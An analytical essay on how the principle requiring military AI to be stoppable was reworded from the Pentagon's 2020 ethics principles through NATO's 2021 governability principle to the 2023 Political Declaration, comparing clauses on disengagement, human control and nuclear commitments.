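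The Pentagon already had a separate 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't fully make up for the deletion. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* (2020) overstates the directive when it describes it as requiring humans to be in control of automated weapons. As the board's report explains, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Weapons that let an operator override them are only one type within that definition. The directive also doesn't apply to AI outside weapons, which is most of what the principles cover.

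Removing "escalatory or other" changed the principle's emphasis but not its scope. The adopted text doesn't mention escalation, which the board particularly feared, and neither do the other four principles. The department's announcement also leaves out the board's separate recommendation for research into "AI competitive and escalatory dynamics".

A change to the "reliable" principle also affects the trigger. The board wanted every system to have a well-defined "domain of use", and the department asked for well-defined "uses". A use is a purpose, such as patrolling a perimeter, while a domain of use would normally also include the conditions, such as which perimeter, in what weather and how far from the border. The department may not have meant anything by the change, but unintended behavior is harder to prove when nobody has written down the conditions.

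### The official explanation

Shanahan told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes, to ensure the language was appropriate for the department. According to Navy Times, he maintained that the final version kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's recommendations.

This is easy to believe for several of the changes. An advisory board can say what human beings should do, but the department can give orders only to its own personnel, so a lawyer would naturally replace "human beings" with the department's personnel. A lawyer might also have wanted to fix the board's last-minute amendment, which clumsily calls for systems "possessing the ability to detect" certain things "and for human or automated disengagement". The obvious fix is to go back to verbs, which leaves "human or automated" with no noun to modify.

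Grammar doesn't explain why the department deleted "escalatory", since the word fit the verbs in the draft. The department did not explain the deletion in its press release or in the news story by Lopez (2020), *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*. JAIC's *A Closer Look*, published by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan directed, mostly reprints the principles. The passage from Esper's memo printed in Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good not evil* (2020) discusses the need to adopt AI faster and America's commitment to lawful behavior, but not the redraft. The department's recording of the briefing, *DOD Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), runs about 46 minutes. If Shanahan or Deasy explained the deletion there, the reporters quoted here did not mention it.

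No reason for cutting "escalatory or other" has been reported, so any explanation is a guess. A lawyer may have struck out the words as surplus, since "or other" already covered every kind of behavior. Or officers may have disliked "escalatory" because it invites dispute, as armed forces sometimes escalate on purpose and an opponent may call almost any move escalatory. The first guess fits Shanahan's account better, and it could be true even if the Pentagon agreed with the board about the danger of escalation.

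Shanahan defended loose wording in general terms, telling reporters that the principles were intentionally broad so that they would not bind the military to specific restrictions that could become outdated. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. This is a sensible reason to leave out the name of a particular kind of neural network, for example, but a much weaker reason to remove the words the department cut from the governable principle. Those words covered the danger of escalation and whether a person or a machine presses the switch, which will both still matter as technology changes.

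### Praise, suspicion and a generous reading

Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman, welcomed the adoption in a statement that the department published with its announcement. He said Esper's decision showed "countries around the world" that the United States and its military were committed to ethics. Schmidt had proposed the "human or automated" language four months earlier, but he didn't mention its removal. He may have thought the meaning survived without those words, as Milo Medin had suggested on the day of the vote. A congratulatory statement in a press release would also have been an unusual place to object. Navy Times quotes Schmidt but not Hillis, the board member with the most reason to object.

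Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist whose research covers military uses of AI, feared that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". Ethics-washing means adopting ethical language to improve an institution's image without changing what it does. She gave the word "appropriate" as an example, saying it was open to many interpretations. That word comes from the "responsible" principle, and the board had used it too, so her criticism applies to the board's list as well as the Pentagon's.

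The department gave her some grounds for worry. Shanahan said the principles were helping to win back support from the technology industry after the protests at Google over Project Maven. Officials declined to name the steering group's members, who would write the detailed guidance, or the person leading that work. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) described the principles as "hazy proposals" with little detail about how the military would apply them on the battlefield.

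Shanahan denied that the principles were only a response to protest, and said the department would be working on them "regardless of the angst in the tech industry". He conceded that the secretive launch of Project Maven would not have met them. He also said the department was on the "ground floor" of its work with AI and had few concrete systems to apply the principles to. The examples he gave from his own center were a maintenance tool for Black Hawk helicopters, cyber defense and software to make military health care more efficient. In early 2020 nobody could yet tell from the department's conduct whether Suchman was right.

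The Arms Control Association read the governable principle more favorably than its wording allows. In its journal in May 2020, Klare wrote that under this "key precept" "human operators" must possess the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The adopted text mentions neither humans nor operators. His reading is natural if the ability belongs to the department, since a department acts through people, but the department could also meet the requirement with an automatic cut-out that no operator controls. Klare had reported the board's "human or automated" compromise the previous December, so he knew the question had been open. His reading describes the rule Hillis had asked for, which neither the board nor the department adopted.

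Shanahan answered critics of the redraft by arguing that the department had in places gone further than the board. He cited the "traceable" principle. The board wanted "technical experts" to understand how AI systems work, and the department extended this to all "relevant personnel". This improvement also helps the governable principle, because a drone operator who understands what the tracking software rewards is more likely to recognize in time that the drone is chasing a truck for no good reason. But understanding the fault doesn't give the operator a way to stop the drone, so a stronger "traceable" principle can't make up for a vaguer shut-off clause.

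Other changes weakened the board's commitments instead. The board proposed making human beings responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the department left out "outcomes". Under "equitable", the board wanted the department to take steps to "avoid" unintended bias, but the department promised steps to "minimize" it. Both edits look like the work of lawyers who hesitated to let the department promise results it couldn't guarantee. Shanahan's one example does not outweigh them.

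Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called the adoption a good first step. She said the military would still have to show that it could critically evaluate the huge collections of data behind its AI and the cybersecurity risks they bring. She also hoped the American example would help establish international norms, because other countries would take the subject more seriously if they saw the United States doing so. Shanahan had already been discussing the subject with allies in Europe, and he said at the briefing that "we have much in common" on the safe and ethical use of AI in military operations. Twenty months later, NATO members agreed on their own list of principles.

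## How did NATO rewrite the principle in 2021?

NATO kept most of the Pentagon's vocabulary but made the wording looser. Its version, "governability", covers how armed forces use AI as well as how they develop it, and mentions the people who work with the machine. It also makes disengagement and deactivation examples of steps an ally might take when a system acts in unintended ways. NATO has since created a board to put its principles into practice, but it does not seem to have published a method for testing whether someone can stop a system.

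### The route from Washington to Brussels

Senior officers at NATO worried about ethical differences between allies before the Pentagon had any AI principles. In 2018 General Denis Mercier, who led the command responsible for modernizing the alliance's forces, warned its civilian and military leaders that such differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together". In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study of allied views for the Georgetown research center CSET, Zoe Stanley-Lockman (2021) writes that this warning set the tone for NATO's later work on the subject.

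Suppose soldiers from two allied countries guard the air base together, and one country forbids its troops to rely on a drone that nobody can recall. If the other country supplies such a drone, the soldiers can't patrol together. CEPA's *NATO leadership on ethical AI is key to future interoperability*, written before the alliance had its principles, warned that in a joint operation one state might bring a system that another could not use. It proposed that NATO agree on shared principles, informed by those of the Pentagon, the European Union and others.

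In early 2020 NATO still had no agreed AI policy. Steven Hill, NATO's former legal adviser, observed in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that national strategies shared some terms but that states might disagree on how to apply them to a particular system. France, for example, had three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of human command. A drone with an automatic boundary but no recall button would satisfy the Pentagon's shut-off clause, but a French officer could well object that it lacked sufficient human control.

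Hill also expected speed to cause friction among members. If AI sped up the alliance's usual procedures, some members might feel that it bypassed the political control of the North Atlantic Council, where they decide by consensus, or might see the faster action as escalatory.

The American idea appeared in the alliance's own magazine, *NATO Review*, in November 2020. An article by the deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit used governability as its example of a national principle that implies "specific design requirements". It suggested that governability might require technical means of detecting and preventing unplanned effects, as well as the ability "to disengage or deactivate in case of unintended behaviour". This is nearly the Pentagon's wording from nine months earlier. It almost certainly came from there, because the United States was still the only country to have adopted ethical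 principles for defense AI when Stanley-Lockman's study came out in August 2021.

Edward Hunter Christie, who held that post when he left NATO in 2020, probably wrote the article. According to the Aspen Institute (2021), he was also the lead author of NATO's 2020 white paper on AI and its lead consultant on the 2021 strategy. If he did write the article, he linked governability directly to a shut-off and later helped develop a strategy in which the shut-off is only an example. He may not have wanted the change, since governments negotiate the text a consultant prepares.

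Those governments had made very different amounts of progress on responsible military AI. Stanley-Lockman sorted six American allies by how much they had published on it. Among the NATO members, she found that France had the most elaborate views, Britain and Canada were still working theirs out, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. In Germany, the foreign office led on the subject, and the argument over banning autonomous weapons overshadowed other questions. A Dutch research agency had listed loss of control, a concern that overlaps with governability, among the risks of AI, but had not turned its list into guidance. She suggested that several smaller allies might be waiting for a multilateral text before writing their own.

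NATO (2021) reported in July 2021 that it was completing its AI strategy and that principles of responsible use would be at its core. Defense ministers agreed to the strategy on October 21, with all 30 members signing on, and NATO released a summary (NATO, 2021). David van Weel, NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, admitted in a webinar that December that publishing such a plan was unusual for the alliance, which he said tries "to keep secrets a lot," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

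NATO released only the summary, which describes the principles as based on "Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora". Neither the drafts nor a record of what each ally asked for during the negotiation seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell which government wanted the shut-off to become an example, or whether any government resisted. If the *NATO Review* article reflected the thinking inside NATO in November 2020, the softer wording entered the text during the following 11 months.

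### What the new wording permits

The table divides NATO's principle into the same parts as the Pentagon's, with an extra row for the human role.

| Part | NATO, October 2021 |
|---|---|
| Duty | "Allies and NATO commit to ensuring" that their AI applications comply |
| Purpose | "developed and used according to their intended functions" |
| Human role | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Detection | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" |
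| Shut-off clause | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" |
| Trigger | "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour" |

The Pentagon promised to "design and engineer" its AI to fulfill its intended functions. NATO's phrase "developed and used" puts a duty on operators as well as engineers. A commander who used the patrol drone to direct mortar fire, a job it wasn't designed for, would violate NATO's governability principle even if the drone performed perfectly. The Pentagon's list covers the use of AI under a different principle, "responsible".

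NATO's "reliability" principle makes it harder for the commander to argue that directing mortars has become one of the drone's intended functions, because it calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them. An ally can add a use case whenever it likes, but it then has to test the drone for the new job.

Stanley-Lockman explains that "responsible use" also fits what NATO can contribute, because its members develop most of their technology nationally or in smaller groups. Many members buy systems that another country's engineers designed. A small air force that buys an American drone can't promise to design and engineer it properly, but it can promise to check it before deployment and use it as intended. The commitment therefore covers the applications that allies "develop and consider for deployment".

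Dropping "design and engineer" also has a drawback. Those verbs required engineers to build in a means of stopping the system, and the *NATO Review* article had likewise treated governability as a design requirement. Under NATO's text, an application need only "allow for" the ability to respond, so an ally might rely on procedure instead. It could, for example, buy a drone with no recall command and give the guards a radio jammer, knowing that the drone lands when it loses its signal. NATO narrows this loophole somewhat by applying the principles "at the various stages" of an application's life, one of which is design.

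The phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" is the most visible addition, since the word "human" doesn't appear in the Pentagon's five principles. The phrase probably comes from diplomacy over autonomous weapons. At UN talks in Geneva in 2019, states adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which deals with human-machine interaction. NATO acknowledges drawing on work in international forums.

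Governments that disagree about human control can all accept the phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction." The interaction could be just a screen showing the operator where the drone is, or a rule that the drone must ask before it leaves the fence. The word "appropriate" lets each ally decide how much interaction to require. Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who accused the Pentagon of ethics-washing, had already complained about this word in 2020.

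A NATO working group set up in 2020 proposed using a stronger phrase, "meaningful human control", for AI outside weapons, such as software for surveillance, planning and decision support. Stanley-Lockman thought the term might feature in the alliance's work on responsible AI, but the six principles don't include it. They also don't provide the human off switch that Danny Hillis had asked the Defense Innovation Board for in 2019. NATO lists human-machine interaction separately from the ability to take steps, and doesn't require that a person take those steps.

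NATO's shut-off clause applies to "systems", not only to "deployed systems" as the Pentagon's does. It therefore covers a prototype on a test range, although a competent range officer would have a way to stop the prototype anyway. The change matters more for software that serves several machines, such as an image-recognition service shared by a base's cameras and drones. Under NATO's wording, a program manager can't justify the lack of a shut-off by saying that only the drones are "deployed".

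### Why "such as" matters most

The Pentagon promised the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's members promise the ability "to take steps", and give disengagement and deactivation as examples. The revised Political Declaration later made a similar change with the words "for example".

Other steps could be safer than shutting the drone off in mid-air. An operator might slow it down, take over the steering, disconnect it from the other drones or switch it to a simpler program. NATO's clause lets an ally choose a response that suits the system, which the Pentagon's clause, read strictly, does not allow.

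A single sentence also has to work for every kind of AI. The *NATO Review* article had distinguished between "enterprise" AI such as personnel software, "mission support" AI such as logistics tools, and "operational" AI such as the control software of unmanned vehicles, where a failure can be most dangerous. It suggested that principles might take account of these levels of risk, but the published principles apply "across all types of AI applications". If a payroll program miscalculates allowances, the right step may be to correct the figures and carry on, so requiring every system to have a shut-off would have seemed excessive.

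The clause sets no minimum for what counts as a "step". Writing an incident report is a step, and so is phoning the border post to warn it that a drone is coming. An ally that could do only these things while its drone chased the truck could argue that it had complied with the literal wording. The more natural reading is that the two examples show the kind of step the drafters meant, one that ends the behavior, but NATO has published no commentary that confirms this. Some allies may have liked the wording because it let each of them read the clause in its own way.

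This flexibility fits how NATO usually handles legal differences. Hill quotes another writer who says the alliance approaches legal questions "pragmatically rather than doctrinally". It expects each member to act lawfully within its own legal framework rather than follow one shared body of law. If the strategy had included a strict shut-off rule, any of the 30 governments could also have blocked it over a weapon they already owned, because NATO decides by consensus.

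Loose wording helps less with the problem that Mercier and CEPA described, because two allies can both comply with the governability principle and still be unable to work together. If one of them owns the drone at the shared base, only that country's operators might have the recall command. Guards from the other country could see the drone cross the border and be unable to stop it, and NATO's principle doesn't require the owner to give them a way to do so.

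### How firmly the text binds allies

"Commit to ensuring" is strong language because it promises a result and not just an effort, but the promise is political. Stanley-Lockman describes NATO as a non-regulatory body, and the published strategy contains no penalty for an ally that fields a system nobody can stop.

The summary also calls the principles "a baseline for Allies", which could mean either a minimum that every member should meet or a starting point for further work. NATO's documents support both readings. The summary notes that some allies already have national principles, which suggests a minimum that allies can exceed. But the same paragraph calls the principles "foundational to the discussion and adoption" of more detailed practices, and the 2020 article had described existing national and UN principles as "a baseline for further consultations". Both phrases suggest a starting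 point.

The principles do not "affect or supersede" existing national and international commitments. The Pentagon's own clause therefore stayed in force, so in 2021 American forces had a stricter rule on shutting off deployed systems than the alliance did. A country with no policy of its own had only NATO's version. An ally with an older, more permissive policy could argue that the new text left it unchanged, but the wording would not support an ally that loosened its rules after 2021.

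The commitment's wording is also awkward for systems already in service, because it refers to AI that allies "develop and consider for deployment". An ally could claim that the commitment doesn't cover a drone it fielded in 2019, since the drone is no longer being considered for deployment. But the commitment also refers to the various stages of an application's life, which suggests that it does cover systems in service, and most readers would probably give that phrase more weight.

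### The review board and its missing standard

In its 2021 strategy, NATO promised to turn the principles into practice, with help from test centers. Air & Space Forces Magazine found NATO's principles similar to the Pentagon's, except that NATO had a plan to verify that its members followed them. "Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," van Weel said at the December webinar. He described centers located with universities, where allies developing AI together could have it checked against common protocols and standards.

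On October 13, 2022, defense ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, according to NATO. Each NATO country nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society. Nikos Loutas, the alliance's head of data and AI policy, has said the board is meant to ensure that the principles are "not just theoretical", as reported in the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

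The board's terms of reference, published by NATO, give it modest powers. It produces toolkits and a certification standard. NATO's own bodies are supposed to comply with the standard once it is ready, but member states may choose whether to use it. Until the standard exists, the people running AI projects within NATO periodically assess their own compliance with the six principles. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

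The terms describe the certification as a "process standard", which normally checks whether a team followed the right procedure rather than what the finished product can do. For the patrol drone, a process standard might check whether the team had considered how to stop it, written down the answer and named someone responsible. A product standard might require the drone to turn back within three seconds of a recall command. A process standard is easier to apply to both payroll software and drones, but a team could pass it with a recall button that works poorly.

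The board began work on the standard on February 7, 2023, and expected to finish by the end of the year. NATO (2023) described the aim as turning the principles into "concrete checks and balances" and mentioned governability first among them, so the alliance did intend to make the idea more exact. But it doesn't seem to have published a finished standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation by an adviser at NATO headquarters, still described the board's job in May 2024 as translating the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits. The presentation's list of milestones since 2021 includes the creation of the board but no certification standard.

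In October 2022 NATO extended all six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", according to its published summary of its plan for autonomous systems. Governability therefore clearly covers the patrol drone. It doesn't cover a machine that follows fixed rules without any AI under that wording, even if the machine is just as hard to stop. NATO also envisages allies combining their machines into "systems of systems" and managing different levels of autonomy among them. The summary doesn't discuss whether one country's operator can halt another country's drone in such a mixed squadron, which matters a great deal.

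### Later strategies, and the question of a test

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 lists governability by name and doesn't reword it. Its main additions concern newer technology and testing. The strategy distinguishes narrow AI, built for a particular task, from multi-purpose "frontier or foundation" models, but doesn't address the difficulty this creates for governability. A principle based on "intended functions" works quite well for a drone that patrols a fence. It is much harder to apply to a general model that an intelligence officer may use both to translate documents and to suggest targets, since almost anything the model does could be called intended.

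The revised strategy, released three years after NATO adopted governability, calls for allied facilities that can determine whether AI applications are safe and comply with the principles. These facilities should be able to test applications under a range of technical, procedural and operational conditions. But the strategy also says that NATO needs a better understanding of which skilled testers, safety bodies and certification services are available.

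None of these published NATO documents (the 2021 summary, the autonomy plan, the board's terms and the revised strategy) explains how to test a shut-off. They contain no required response time and no procedure for checking that a recall works when an enemy is jamming the radio, and they don't specify who should watch the test or what result would count as a failure. An ally that wanted to show that its drone was governable would have to design its own test.

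Unpublished guidance may be more specific. In the autumn of 2024 Matthew Johnson, who ran the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, told a conference that his team and NATO had developed a NATO version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist for program managers. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, they had matched it to NATO's principles, but this version is not public. Johnson hoped such tools would eventually let one country accept another's certification of an AI model without repeating the work. That would help solve the problem at the shared air base, provided that the certificate covers the recall command.

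NATO's publications since then have added little on this point. On August 6, 2025, NATO (2025) approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework. Better data may make the tracking software less likely to mistake a farm truck for an intruder, but the guards still need a way to stop the drone when that happens.

By 2026 the agreement behind the principles was in doubt. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, European allies had assumed that American policy would stay within the common principles and that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would comply with them. The brief argues that the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". NATO's wording makes each ally answerable for the AI it considers deploying, whoever built it. A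 European air force that buys American drones can therefore no longer rely on American policy for assurance, and will have to check for itself whether it can call the drones back.

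## How did the clause change between the two versions of the Political Declaration?

The first version of the Political Declaration, released in February 2023, had a shut-off clause almost identical to the Pentagon's. The November version calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failure and gives disengaging or deactivating a system only as an example. The revision also dropped a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. No other government had publicly endorsed the first version, but 58 states had endorsed the second by the end of 2024. The United States has since stopped leading the work.

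The State Department presented the February text in The Hague at the first REAIM summit, on responsible AI in the military domain. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes it as an international version of the principles that the Pentagon and NATO already had. The drafters chose the Pentagon's wording over NATO's for the shut-off clause. They also split the governable principle between two items, and the November text keeps the split. One item calls for AI to be "designed and engineered to fulfill" its intended functions, and a later one covers detecting problems and stopping the system.

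The table compares the February and November versions of the later item. The February wording comes from Inside Unmanned Systems, and the November wording comes from the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

| Part | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "States should design and engineer military AI capabilities" | "States should implement appropriate safeguards" |
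| Detection | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | the same ability, but introduced by "such as" |
| Shut-off clause | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |
| Trigger | "that demonstrate unintended behavior" | "when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior" |
| Failures covered | "other appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of serious failures" | "to mitigate risks of failures in military AI capabilities" |

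### A double step down

Under the February text, an army with a patrol drone that nobody could stop fell short of the declaration, whatever other precautions it had taken. The November text requires the army to have appropriate safeguards but does not specifically require an off switch. The phrase "such as" makes detecting problems and responding to them examples of safeguards, and "for example" makes disengaging or deactivating the drone an example of a response.

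An army could use either phrase to justify a drone without an off switch. Under the second, it could respond to the chase by phoning the border post, much as NATO's "such as" allows. Under the first, it wouldn't need to be able to respond at all. It could argue that a small battery, which keeps the drone from flying more than a few miles, is a sufficient safeguard. NATO's members can't make that argument, because they committed to having both the ability to detect unintended consequences and the ability to take steps. On this point, the November declaration is the loosest of the six wordings.

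The drafters also removed "design and engineer" from this item. States now "implement" safeguards, which could mean writing a procedure or training the guards. The item on intended functions keeps both verbs, so engineers are still supposed to build the drone for its job, but the declaration no longer specifies that they should include a way to stop it.

The February wording called on states to design AI capabilities "so that they possess" the ability to stop deployed systems, and "they" most naturally means the capabilities. The Pentagon's sentence had left it unclear whether the machine or the department must have this ability. The State Department's wording gave it to the machine, perhaps by accident. The November text doesn't specify who or what responds, so a guard with a recall button fits it better than the February wording.

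Changing "serious failures" to "failures" widened the item's reach, but by less than it appears to. In the February version, "serious" limited only the additional safeguards, while the ability to stop a system already applied to any unintended behavior, however trivial. The November version puts everything under a single, softer duty to "mitigate" the risk of failures, which means reducing it by an unspecified amount. Lucy Suchman's criticism of the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's principles applies more strongly to this version, because the word now qualifies the whole item.

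The November text also omits February's suggestion that states could borrow safeguards from other military systems and from civilian AI. For the patrol drone, engineers might have looked at how missile ranges deal with a stray missile, or at the software that keeps consumer drones away from airports. Because the February sentence said only that safeguards "may be drawn" from these sources, deleting it removed no duty.

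### Other changes that affect stopping a system

Under the February version, relevant personnel were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", when they developed, deployed or used military AI. The November version keeps the reference to appropriate care but omits the phrase about human judgment. It also drops the nuclear commitment, so none of the ten remaining measures contains the word "human". The word still appears in the introduction, in the phrase "responsible human chain of command and control". A government could cite that phrase to argue that a person should be able to stop a drone, but the phrase concerns accountability and doesn't mention the ability to switch a system off.

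Two other changes help the people who would have to use these safeguards. The November text calls for training that reduces "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A guard who assumes the drone is right to follow the truck won't call it back, even if the recall button works. The revised text also requires a system's methods, data and design documents to be "transparent to" the relevant defense personnel as well as auditable by them. The February text had called for auditable methods without limiting who could audit them. In their commentary on the declaration, Steene, a Pentagon adviser, and Jenks explain that the new item isn't meant to give access to anyone outside a country's defense establishment. A neighboring state would therefore have to trust the drone's safeguards without inspecting them.

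The revised item on testing may protect an off switch indirectly. It covers AI that keeps learning or updating after deployment, and calls on states to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The February version called for a monitoring process with the same aim, while the November version gives monitoring only as an example of how to achieve it. A recall command is plausibly a critical safety feature, so an army that installs one on a drone that keeps learning should check that the drone still obeys it after an update. The revised item allows more choice of method but still calls for a definite result that can be tested, whereas the shut-off clause calls only for a lower risk of failure.

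The introduction's wording on when the measures apply also changed. In February they applied "across the life cycle" of military AI and in its "development, deployment, and use". In November this became "relevant stages" of the life cycle and "development, deployment, or use". The "or" suits a country that buys all its drones abroad and develops nothing, but it could also suit one that wants to leave the safeguards to the manufacturer.

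The last item in the February version called for continued discussions, including on how to apply the declaration to exports of military AI. The later version moves the discussions to a closing list of commitments and drops the reference to exports. The omission matters for governability because a buyer can't easily add a recall command to a drone that its maker sold without one.

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, which compares the two versions, Depp (2024) mistakenly reports that the revision "completely abandoned" the commitment to keep talking and to win over other states. The revision moved both promises to its closing list. That move and the deletion of the nuclear item reduced the number of statements from twelve to ten.

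### The nuclear commitment

The November text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The second of February's twelve statements had called on states to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on their use. It would have allowed software that screens radar data for incoming missiles, provided that people stayed involved and in control. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* put the statement in its headline and overstated it as keeping AI from having any involvement in nuclear weapons employment.

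Neither version's list of measures mentions escalation, the danger that the Defense Innovation Board had named in its own shut-off clause. The nuclear statement was the closest the declaration came to addressing it. That statement required people to be involved all along, whereas an operator uses an off switch only after a system has started to misbehave. A warning program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack may mislead a head of state before anyone realizes it needs to be switched off. The November text still covers such a program, since it applies to all military AI, but each state can decide which safeguards are appropriate.

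Depp, then a research associate at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes the deletion to many signatories' concern that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimize the weapons. He doesn't name the states or quote an official. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, give the same explanation but cite Depp for it, so their chapter isn't independent evidence. The explanation is still plausible, because a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons may not want to sign rules for operating them.

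Depp expected the deletion to have little effect on American policy. The United States had made the same commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and joined France and Britain in a statement with almost identical wording. The deletion mattered more for other nuclear powers such as India, Pakistan and Israel, which had made no such statement and had not signed the declaration. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, also noticed the omission and proposed that the nuclear powers make a separate commitment, which she thought "could be an easy win".

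The wording returned in September 2024, when the closing document of the second REAIM summit, in Seoul, called it essential to maintain human control and involvement in nuclear weapons employment, according to Fortune (2024). Palayer and Bruun count 63 countries that adopted the document, so many governments evidently could accept such language less than a year after the State Department had removed it. China, which has nuclear weapons, attended the summit but didn't endorse the document, mainly because of the nuclear passage, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The same idea had already put off opponents of nuclear weapons.

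A UN resolution on military AI later in 2024 broadly followed the Seoul document but left out weapons of mass destruction. It passed by 159 votes to 2. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and no nuclear-armed state supported it.

### Why the drafters loosened the clause

According to Depp, most of the changes came from "haggling over individual words" with governments that the United States wanted as signatories. Palayer and Bruun write that limited support for the first version prompted the revisions. Steene and Jenks credit American officials and "allies and partners" for the declaration, which fits these accounts, but they comment only on the November wording and don't compare it with February's.

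None of them explains the new shut-off clause. Depp and Kahn both list the changes between the versions, but neither mentions that disengaging and deactivating had become examples instead of requirements. Depp considered every change except the nuclear deletion either a step in the right direction or "exceedingly minor". The change to the shut-off clause fits neither group easily, because it removed the only specific thing a state had to be able to do when its AI misbehaved.

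Part of the change may have come from NATO's wording. The phrase "when such systems demonstrate" appears in NATO's clause and the November declaration, but not in the Pentagon's clause or the February version of the declaration. The item on bias changed from the Pentagon's "deliberate steps" in February to "proactive steps" in November, which Steene and Jenks point out is close to NATO's principle. According to Depp, more than half of the countries that signed were European. NATO members therefore probably asked for language they had already accepted in 2021, though this is an inference from the texts.

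NATO's influence can't explain the other weakening of the clause, because NATO's members did commit to detection and response. We can only guess at the reason. Some countries with little military AI may not have wanted to promise abilities they didn't know how to build. Or the drafters may have wanted one sentence that suited both payroll software and drones, and found it simplest to make everything after "safeguards" an example.

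Events at the summit in The Hague offer some evidence that firm wording deterred governments. Fifty-seven governments there, including China's, agreed to a separate "call to action", which Kahn describes as introducing no substantial new measures. None of them publicly endorsed the more specific American declaration. The comparison is rough, though, because the Dutch and South Korean hosts had brought governments together for a joint statement, while the United States had only just unveiled its own text. Some governments may also have objected more to the declaration's American authorship than to its content.

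### How Steene and Jenks read the new text

Because Steene helped develop the declaration, his commentary with Jenks is the best available guide to what the drafters meant. It carries less weight than the declaration, which more than 50 governments endorsed, because those governments do not necessarily share the two men's views. Steene and Jenks discuss the shut-off clause, paragraph J of the November version, in some detail.

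On this reading, the clause applies to "any and all" military AI, including payroll programs. It also covers the unintended consequences of lawful conduct, so a state can't excuse the drone's chase by showing that the chase was legal.

Steene and Jenks also say that, to decide whether a safeguard is "appropriate", a state should consider the consequences of the failure it guards against. Serious consequences call for more stringent safeguards than merely undesirable ones do. This probably explains why the drafters could delete "serious" from the text. The February version required further safeguards above a threshold, which this reading replaces with a sliding scale.

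It makes sense for the strictness of safeguards to vary across so many kinds of software. A clerk can correct the record if a payroll program pays a sergeant twice, so the army doesn't need an emergency stop for that program. But when an armed drone heads for a border, it is hard to think of a strict enough safeguard that doesn't include some way to end the flight. On this reading, the November clause still requires an off switch for the systems where it matters most.

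Each state weighs the consequences of a failure for itself and in advance. Planners might class the patrol drone as low-consequence because it carries no weapons. That would be right on most nights, but not if the drone crossed into view of hostile troops. The consequences depend on where the drone is and who is watching, and the planners may not know either when they choose its safeguards. The February text avoided this problem by requiring the same ability for every system, though this meant requiring it for payroll software too.

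Steene and Jenks add that safeguards can operate during stages such as design and development, and "not only when the system is being used in operations". This supports the loosest reading of the clause. If a careful design review counts as a safeguard, a state could comply without being able to stop the system in the field. But they also advise readers to treat the declaration's measures as a whole, and a state that followed all the advice on testing, training and well-defined uses would lose control of fewer drones.

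Their one concrete example, the AI-enabled self-destruct system on space launch vehicles, is an odd choice for a clause about failures in military AI, because the AI is the safeguard and the part that fails may be a valve or an engine with no AI in it. If an armed force operates the self-destruct system, it is itself a military AI capability, so paragraph J would apply to it too, and its engineers would need some protection against it blowing up a healthy rocket. The example shows that at least one of the people behind the text had no objection to a machine stopping a failing system. It also shows how much the right response depends on the surroundings, since destroying a stray rocket over empty ocean protects people, but destroying the patrol drone over a village could hurt them.

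### A summary firmer than the text

Steene and Jenks quote an official summary that makes the declaration sound stronger than it is. According to the summary, senior officials should review high-consequence applications, and these applications should be "capable of being deactivated" if they do not behave as intended. A reader would conclude that every endorsing state has promised to be able to turn off its most dangerous AI.

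The text contains no such promise. It covers all military AI, not just high-consequence systems, and mentions deactivation only as an example within another example. The summary is therefore both narrower and firmer than paragraph J. It fits the February version better, because that version required the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. For the November version, the summary is closer to a prediction of what a careful state would do if it followed Steene and Jenks's recommendation to match its safeguards to the consequences.

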